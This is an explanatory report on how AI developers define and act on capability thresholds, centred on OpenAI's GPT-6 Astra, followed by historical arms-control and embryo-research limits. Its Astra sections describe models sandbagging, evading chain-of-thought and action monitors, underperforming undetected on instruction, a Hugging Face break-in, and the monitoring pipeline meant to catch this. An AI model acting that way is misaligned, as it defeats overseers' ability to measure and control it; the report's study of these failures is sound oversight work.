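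A company can treat a threshold as reached before anyone has shown that a model reached it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough away. If it could not, it needed the safeguards, regardless of the model's actual capabilities.

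OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra before its release. On 7 August 2026, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. A company that waited for proof before acting would have lost most of a month.

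OpenAI had not made this a strict rule. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and may find that a model is below a threshold if its automated scores are low enough. But the framework calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, as well as those that already have. Google goes further for one risk, stealth and situational awareness, by including the doubt in the definition. A model reaches the level for this risk when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

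The rule still leaves room for judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one that crossing the threshold would have required. This was cautious, and it also meant that Anthropic did not have to specify how much doubt would count as crossing the threshold.

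The rule gives developers a reason to build better tests, because a developer with poor tests will run out of evidence that its model lacks the ability earlier, and so have to adopt safeguards sooner. But a company that wants to avoid the safeguards can also respond to a saturated test by writing a harder one, which the model fails, and then declare the ability absent. The harder test may be fair, since it may be closer to the real task. Outsiders can judge this only if the company publishes both tests or lets someone independent run them.

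### Why tests tend to underestimate a model

A low test score can rule out an ability only if testers get the model to perform at or near its best. Doing this is called elicitation, and it may require training away the model's refusals, giving it software tools, letting it reason at length, or letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. If testers do less than a determined attacker would, they will underestimate the danger.

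In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the effect was probably small. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best tools available, and still regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might get from the model later. This is reasonable because tools keep improving after release and users can use far more computation on a question than testers did.

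Google makes an exception for automated research. It expects attackers to put more effort into misusing a model than it puts into testing for misuse, but it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google to speed up AI research. It can therefore look at how much its models are helping its own researchers. This is probably the best evidence available for any of the thresholds because it comes from real work, but only Google can see it.

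A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for when a model performs differently in tests than in real use, in a way that makes the results invalid. It plans either to find methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume the model has the highest ability consistent with the results. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model hides an ability, more questions of the same kind won't help, so the tester needs evidence that the model can't easily control, such as what it does in ordinary use or what researchers can find in its internal computations.

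Random errors in a test partly cancel out over many questions, but weak elicitation and sandbagging both make a model look less capable than it is. The allowance for error in the calculation above should therefore be larger than one based only on the variation in repeated scores. If better elicitation could improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, the margin would have to be at least 20 even with no time for preparation.

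### How public rules adopt company thresholds

GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Governments first endorsed the approach at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies made their promise about intolerable risks and also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By late 2025, the comparison covered twelve developers with published policies and listed capability thresholds as the first element they shared.

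The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Companies sort each risk into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The code also appears to require at least one tier above a company's current models. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, with a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers". A company can complete that section only if it has defined a tier that its models have not reached and has forecast when they will. The sample is good evidence of the requirement but not proof, because METR cautions that it may not follow the code in every respect.

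Such a forecast would be valuable to a regulator. If a company expected to reach a tier in 2028 but reached it in 2026, the regulator would know that the company's margins were too small, and the company could hardly claim that it had not been asked to forecast its progress.

The European rules may also have widened the list of risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that this document shows how its practices align with the EU code and California's law. There is no public information on whether the manipulation tiers have changed how OpenAI trains or releases any model.

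SB 53 is less demanding about thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses them, but the law does not require a threshold above the company's current models, a warning level or a forecast. A developer could comply with thresholds that its models passed long ago, provided it described them accurately and did what it said it would.

The law's harm threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, is also far below the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law and still be below every threshold in a company's best-known policy. Both companies address the legal requirements in separate compliance documents. An official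 who wants to fine one of them for breaking its own rules will probably have to start with those documents rather than the policies most debated in public.

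## What did AI companies do when their models reached these capability thresholds?

When a model reached a capability threshold, or came too close for the companies to rule it out, Anthropic and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. This was mostly what they had promised, because only the highest thresholds call for a halt. The table lists the main crossings the two companies declared between May 2025 and October 2026.

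| Threshold | Reached | What the company had promised | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI Safety Level 3 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 (not ruled out) | Stronger protection against misuse and theft | Released the model with that protection; announced no delay |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | July 2025, ChatGPT agent (not ruled out) | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security | Released the product with the safeguards on; announced no delay |
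| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex (not ruled out) | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use | Released the model with monitoring and limits on advanced uses; announced no delay |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Not ruled out on 7 August 2026, confirmed on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards | Paused part of the work, then released the model on 3 September with advanced cyber uses restricted |
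| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | October 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra | The same | Released the model widely with Astra's protections |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, it released every model under the second level, which meant training the models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the third level as protection against sophisticated non-state attackers.

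According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on these protections when its leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but it thought one of its next models might. It then released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 without having determined whether the model required it, because its policy demanded the higher level in cases of doubt. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, under Level 2.

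The public first heard about the evidence by accident, when *TIME* put an article online and then temporarily took it down. According to the blog post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the article reported that safety evaluators had found that Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. The post accuses Anthropic of retreating from its promises, and the company had revised its policy that same month. But Anthropic kept the central promise, to protect a model whose dangerous capabilities it could not rule out. The early preparation may also explain why it announced no delay.

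### OpenAI's two High thresholds

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, three months before it first treated a product as High in biology. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in its decisions, and promised to start working on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. In June it published its preparations for a model that would be High in biology.

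The product was ChatGPT agent, which can browse, gather data and act on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported on 18 July that it was the first OpenAI product with this classification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, the safety report released with the product, acknowledges that the company applied the classification without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, found that the agent scored about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

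If the scores had hardly moved, the classification came from a more cautious judgment or from what the product could do with its new tools. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precaution as a practice other developers should copy. The outside review noted that OpenAI had until then argued that its models were safe because they were not capable enough to be dangerous. From ChatGPT agent onwards, the argument depended on the safeguards working.

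OpenAI gave more warning before its models reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. In November 2025 it judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the threshold but expected its models to cross it soon. It then announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it would plan as though each new model could be High. In describing that level, OpenAI's framework refers to automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets", whereas the post refers to either working exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds harder, or meaningful help with stealthy intrusions, which sounds easier. Anyone who relied on the post would have struggled to tell whether the threshold had moved.

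On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* again explains that the company did so because it could not rule the capability out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, omitted this uncertainty when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards included training to refuse, automated monitoring and a programme that gave trusted users access to advanced capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when the monitors detected high-risk activity, they sent the request to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cyber skills.

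These measures mostly addressed misuse by outsiders. Once OpenAI used a High cyber model internally on a large scale, the framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI warned in the framework that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. In July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was not monitoring all the training and other runs in which models used tools. Whether that broke the framework depends on whether a test run counts as "large-scale internal deployment", which is unclear to an outsider.

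### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the 2023 pledge to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the exception is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one and leave the world no safer. But the leading developers are usually close in capability, so the exception could cover nearly every case in which the pledge would have mattered. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

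OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors, but it is narrower. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. A competitor's expected progress does not trigger the clause. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's announcements about Astra did not invoke this clause.

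Anthropic's new policy has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic already had the safeguards for known weapons, so reaching CB-1 required little new work.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called it "a bit of a script flip" that by August OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic, traditionally more cautious in public, was not. Anthropic replied that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI was reporting.

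### Astra, from doubt to release

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

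OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer because of the Hugging Face incident. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported that the largest planned run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

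The same post describes the new monitoring:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events.
3. If an investigator finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams.
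4. The staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation used by the work it covers. That substantial, ongoing increase is better evidence of a change in conduct than a statement of principle would be.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the company considered the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

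The strongest evidence for the designation came from tests in which experts gave Astra a target and a goal, then supervised it only for safety and to check its results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the model looked for unknown flaws in a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the commercial version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the commercial version, which took another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

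The automated scores were less reliable. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

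Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both parts of OpenAI's Critical definition refer to hardened systems or targets, so OpenAI could have argued from these results that Astra fell short. Instead, it gave more weight to its own browser and operating-system tests and accepted the stricter classification.

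### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

In August, OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. It had promised to halt until it had specified a Critical standard of safeguards, and whether it kept that promise depends on when Astra reached the threshold.

If the relevant date is 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the capability, a strict reader would expect all development to stop until the Critical standard existed, and a partial pause would not be enough. OpenAI could reply that the security requirements it announced that day were the start of such a standard, and that it paused everything that did not meet them.

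If the date is 1 September instead, the halt never applied, because OpenAI declared at the same time that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. The framework gives this reading some support. It calls for extra safeguards during the development of a model that the company only forecasts will become Critical, but it does not mention a halt.

OpenAI's conduct is therefore defensible under the wording of its promise. But the episode also exposes a weakness in that promise. The company decides both when a model has crossed a threshold and what counts as adequate protection, so it can always finish the safeguards before it declares that a model has crossed it. That is sensible planning if the company is acting in good faith, but a less careful company could easily use it to avoid ever having to stop.

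In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not meet this expectation either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, but the designation two weeks later still used the 2025 version. Because OpenAI had not published a Critical standard before it needed one, outsiders could compare Astra's safeguards only with requirements the company had drawn up while preparing the model for release.

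### What users got, and how strong the safeguards were

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI initially limited Astra's use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to expand access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

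Against attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, known as jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including separate classifiers and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. But the calculation shows why the company doesn't rely on refusals alone.

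OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added decoys, so that a model could try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though Astra may have done well partly because OpenAI had trained it with that incident in mind. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

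The system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy while a monitor read only its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. When Astra did not know about the monitor, the monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. This result is less worrying because OpenAI's internal system examines both actions and reasoning. But in another experiment, when OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage code, it sometimes evaded even a monitor that saw both.

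### The thresholds Astra did not reach

OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical in biology, and below High in AI self-improvement. These ratings meant that OpenAI did not have to halt or add further safeguards in those areas.

OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, to check whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold for biology. In the test it had used before, the model predicts how well altered virus shells will package their contents, a step in designing viruses that carry genes into cells. Astra scored 0.528, below the 0.600 that OpenAI had chosen as a sign of possible Critical ability. OpenAI calls its score thresholds preliminary, and it set those for the new tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

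OpenAI retired two older tests at the same time. It had started on the replacements before it tested Astra and published the results of both sets, which lessens the suspicion that comes with replacing tests while judging a model. Astra did not reach the chosen threshold on any of the tests. In one of the old tests, the models were not supposed to know how many correct answers each question had, but some versions worked it out from a setting whose name included "single_true".

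The bigger doubt is whether OpenAI would notice if a model deliberately scored low. To test this, it instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This is not evidence that Astra underperformed on its own initiative, but it does make a low score from Astra weaker evidence of safety than the same score from Sol.

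OpenAI has begun preparing for the Critical biology threshold with threat scenarios and a two-day workshop for 25 scientists and biosecurity experts. It is also expanding its list of possible safeguards. This work may lead OpenAI to publish a standard before a model crosses the threshold, which it failed to do for cybersecurity.

### Conduct and text

In late October, less than two months after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, another model that meets its Critical cyber threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI made it available to individual subscribers on the Plus plan and above, as well as to businesses and developers, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. OpenAI's suggested uses include reading invoices. Terra kept the protections built for Astra, so OpenAI seems to have added few new ones. Reusing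 the protections is reasonable if they work, but many more people now use Critical models, and a weakness in the shared safeguards would affect all of them.

The Astra crossing led to the largest changes in conduct, though the threshold was only partly responsible. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and would presumably have happened without the Critical finding. OpenAI attributes its strictest security for Astra workloads and its monitoring of all Astra's tool use to that finding, and the limits on advanced cyber work served the same purpose. For Opus 4 and the two High cases, the companies changed the protections that came with a release but didn't announce any effect on its date.

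The companies revised their safety policies at different points. Before any declared crossing had required it to stop, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, and it has twice reworded its threshold for automated research as its models came closer to it. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework when it designated Astra as Critical, but its promise to halt was still in force. If a developer keeps its original policy in force when a model crosses a threshold, outsiders can at least compare what it promised with what it did.

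OpenAI later restricted GPT-6.1 Astra more tightly than Astra and Terra, which both reached the Critical threshold and are on sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under rules about how a model behaves and how well the company can control it, which apply whether or not the model has crossed a new capability threshold.

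## What happened to earlier limits set above existing weapons and research?

The first AI thresholds date from 2023 and have been crossed only a handful of times, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. Since 1922, governments have also set limits on warships, missiles, nuclear weapons and laboratory embryos that little or nothing exceeded at the time. Enough time has passed to see what people did when they reached those limits.

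These older limits capped what was allowed, while most AI thresholds trigger requirements such as reporting. The older cases are therefore better evidence of how people behave around a fixed number than of whether reporting works.

### Cruisers after 1922

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build battleships. They agreed to scrap many of their battleships and to build almost none for ten years. The Americans also wanted fixed ratios between the navies' smaller ships but failed to get them, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, reports that the dispute grew so heated that the delegates dropped any limit on the number of smaller warships and limited only the size and guns of each ship.

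This mattered most for cruisers, the fast ships that scouted for battle fleets and protected trade. Article XI of the treaty limited them to 10,000 tons, and Article XII limited their guns to 8 inches. The delegates based these figures on Britain's Hawkins class, which displaced a little under 10,000 tons and had 7.5-inch guns. Most modern cruisers were far smaller. The new American Omaha class, for example, displaced about 7,000 tons and had 6-inch guns. Some old armoured cruisers exceeded both limits, but navies no longer built that type.

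Historians often claim that navies then built up to the limit, and the construction dates support them. The five governments deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, according to San Diego State University's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Between 1924 and 1926, all five navies began building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The limit became binding in about the time it takes to design a ship. Japan's Myōkō class and Italy's Trento class both came out heavier than 10,000 tons.

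The treaty was only part of the reason navies built large cruisers. Britain had designed the Hawkins class during the First World War, and Japanese designers were working on a cruiser with guns of almost 8 inches around the time the delegates met. Without a treaty, cruisers might have grown past 10,000 tons. But the treaty kept navies from spending their money on battleships and did not limit the number of cruisers. Once one navy started building cruisers of the maximum size, a rival with smaller ones risked losing a fight against them. The treaty probably reduced naval spending overall while increasing the share that went to large cruisers.

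Britain soon regretted the limit, which had been based on one of its own ships. Its naval planners wanted 70 cruisers to police the empire, but according to Weapons and Warfare, Britain could not afford that many at 10,000 tons each. It tried to lower the maximum size at a conference in Geneva in 1927, which failed, and tried again in London in 1930.

The London treaty of 1930 added the limit on numbers that the Washington delegates had dropped. It separated heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches, from light ones. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, while France and Italy stayed out of this part of the treaty. The British and Japanese totals matched the newer heavy cruisers that each country had already built or started. The United States had fewer than its allowance and later built exactly 18. The Hawkins class, on which the original limit was based,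 now counted as heavy because of its guns, so Britain had to disarm or retire those ships.

Competition then moved to light cruisers, for which the treaty limited total tonnage but not the number of guns on each ship. Ships of Japan's Mogami class and the American Brooklyn class each carried fifteen guns of about 6 inches, on hulls nearly as large as a heavy cruiser's. After leaving the treaties, Japan replaced the Mogami class's guns with 8-inch ones.

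The treaty also accommodated existing ships. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces an article that capped submarines at 2,000 tons but allowed each country three of up to 2,800 tons. The United States had exactly three submarines in that range, built or nearly finished, so the exception let it keep them while the cap restricted future designs.

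A further treaty in 1936 included a limit that could change without new negotiations. It restricted battleship guns to 14 inches, but only if the other signatories of the Washington treaty agreed, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. Japan had already given notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

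### Missiles after Vladivostok

In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings for their long-range nuclear forces. Each side could have up to 2,400 intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers in total. Of these, up to 1,320 could be missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. These ceilings became the framework for SALT II, a treaty the two countries signed in June 1979.

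Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the United States had kept 1,054 intercontinental and 656 submarine-launched missiles since 1967 but was fitting many of them with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union increased its intercontinental missiles from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the first round of talks, which ended in 1972, but had barely begun to deploy multiple warheads when Ford and Brezhnev met. The table compares the Vladivostok ceilings with the figures the two governments exchanged when they signed SALT II.

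| | Ceiling | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for missiles with multiple warheads | 1,320 | 1,046 | 752 |

The overall ceiling was therefore close to what both sides had, while the ceiling on missiles with multiple warheads left plenty of room for growth, especially for the Soviet Union. Critics, including Senator Henry Jackson, objected that the ceilings were too high and would let both countries continue a build-up they had already planned. Because the ceilings counted launchers, they also left most of the growth in warheads unrestricted. A country with ten warheads on each of 1,320 missiles and one on each of its other 1,080 launchers would have 14,280 warheads and still be within both ceilings.

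In remarks published by the Ford Presidential Library, Ford argued that the ceilings were well below the forces that each side would otherwise have been expected to build. His argument is plausible because the Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 intercontinental missiles a year. At that rate, it would have added about 2,200 more by 1985, when the agreement would expire, and the overall ceiling ruled that out. But this is a worst-case projection, because a 1972 agreement had already frozen the number of missile launchers until 1977.

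Ford also gave the critics some support by telling reporters that the United States had an obligation to keep its forces up to the ceiling, which made the maximum sound like a target.

The ceilings were high partly because they were equal, which pushed them up towards the size of the larger arsenal. Ford's advisers had considered letting the Soviet Union have more launchers and the United States more missiles with multiple warheads. Ford recalls in his memoirs, as quoted by the Ford Presidential Library, that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to insist on equal numbers of missiles. Equal ceilings were easier to defend in Washington, but setting them well below the American total would have required the Soviet Union to scrap hundreds of launchers.

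SALT II would have begun to reverse the build-up. Article III of the treaty (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project) would have lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 starting in 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 104 launchers to meet the initial ceiling and another 150 to meet the lower one. But after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The treaty never took effect, and the Soviet Union kept its surplus launchers.

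Both governments nevertheless promised to respect most of the limits, and for several years they gave up little by doing so. In 1985 the United States dismantled an older missile submarine so that a new one would not put it over a SALT II limit on multiple-warhead missiles. President Ronald Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, and that November the United States exceeded the ceiling of 1,320, which by then also covered bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles.

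The number of launchers stayed roughly level, as Ford had promised, though the American number had been level since 1967 without any agreement. But the number of warheads grew, as the critics had feared, and by most estimates Soviet strategic warheads at least tripled between 1974 and 1986.

### A limit on nuclear tests

Four months before Vladivostok, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries had already tested weapons of several megatons underground, so the limit was not set above existing weapons, but it was higher than most of the tests they wanted to conduct.

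The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976, and the United States carried out a series of larger tests before the deadline. The very large tests stopped after that date, although the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. The ban therefore changed both countries' behavior, but the long grace period let them first test some weapons that would soon be too large to test under the limit.

Compliance was difficult to measure. Seismologists estimated the yield of a foreign test from its shock waves, and a test that appeared to be 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, which many seismologists disputed. A regulator who relies on outside estimates of training compute would face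 similar arguments about models near a threshold, because those estimates also vary widely.

### A ban on something nobody had built

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits countries from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. No country had done so by 1971, so the absence of any known violation since then is weak evidence that the treaty prevented anything.

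The value of this record as evidence for the treaty depends on the chance that some country would have deployed seabed weapons without a treaty. Suppose that chance was 5 per cent. The chance of seeing no deployments would then be 100 per cent with a completely effective treaty and 95 per cent with one that had no effect, so that outcome would be only 1.05 times as likely with the effective treaty. If the chance of deployment without a treaty had been 80 per cent, seeing no deployments would be five times as likely with the effective treaty, and would be good evidence that the treaty worked.

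The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Missile submarines, which the treaty doesn't restrict, already let a country hide weapons under the sea, and they can move if an enemy finds them, while a launcher fixed to the seabed can't. Countries outside the treaty are the closest thing to a control group, and they behaved like its members. France never signed the treaty, and China joined only in 1991, yet neither is known to have placed nuclear weapons on the seabed while it was free to.

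Government archives could provide better evidence, such as records of a military service asking for money to develop a seabed weapon and officials refusing because of the treaty. Evidence that the request was serious would also help, since military planners study many weapons that nobody intends to build. Even without such evidence, a treaty might be worth having, because a government loses almost nothing by giving up a weapon it doesn't want, and a future government that changes its mind would have to withdraw openly or cheat.

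### Embryo research and the 14-day rule

Scientists who study human embryos in a laboratory usually have to stop by the fourteenth day after fertilisation. Genetic Literacy Project's *IVF 14-day rule* (2021) dates the rule to 1979, when an American advisory board endorsed embryo research in principle. In Britain, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, and Parliament put it into law in 1990. Researchers at the time could keep embryos alive for only a few days, probably no more than half the limit.

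The 14-day limit on human embryo research reflects roughly when the primitive streak appears. This line of cells marks where the body's main axis will form. According to the HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, British law sets the limit at 14 days or at the appearance of the streak, whichever comes first. Warnock preferred a count of days because it was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

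The law had an immediate effect, even though no laboratory could yet reach the limit, because it made research before day 14 legal. Veitch reported in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* that ministers had offered members of Parliament a choice between allowing experiments under strict limits and effectively banning them. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge later wrote that the rule had allowed essential research to proceed despite strong opposition, notably from religious groups. Scientists could continue their existing experiments in exchange for giving up ones they could not yet do.

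The 1979 report had a different effect in the United States. In *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, Kheriaty, who opposes such research, writes that the board's charter expired before it approved any projects. Federal rules still required its approval, so the government could not fund embryo research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Since 1996 Congress has prohibited federal funding for research that destroys embryos. These restrictions may be one reason nobody approached day 14 for decades, so the delay cannot be attributed to the rule alone.

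The rule first stopped real experiments in 2016, 32 years after Warnock's report. Teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos developing for 12 to 13 days. They then destroyed the embryos to comply with the limit, according to The Verge Today's *Cambridge rockefeller university human embryo study ethics limit*. Scientists immediately began to argue openly for changing the rule. A commentary published with the experiments suggested revisiting it, and said it had worked "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it".

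In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, became the first to drop its ban on growing human embryos past 14 days. Courthouse News' *Barrier to Human Embryo Research Lifted* (2021) reports that the society set no new limit but listed conditions, including public support, that researchers should meet first. Kathy Niakan, a biologist who helped to write the guidelines, said they were "not a green light". Medical journals widely accept the society's standards, but the standards cannot override national law, so longer experiments remained illegal in countries such as Britain and Australia.

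National law has barely changed. In 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the British limit from 14 to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, 2024). Two years later Parliament had not acted. In June 2026 Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, told the House of Lords that Parliament had updated the 1990 Act by statute only once, in 2008, and suggested a power to extend the limit through secondary legislation (Hansard, 2026). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, is still reviewing the options, and its *Public dialogue* page, updated in December 2026, describes the 14-day limit as current law.

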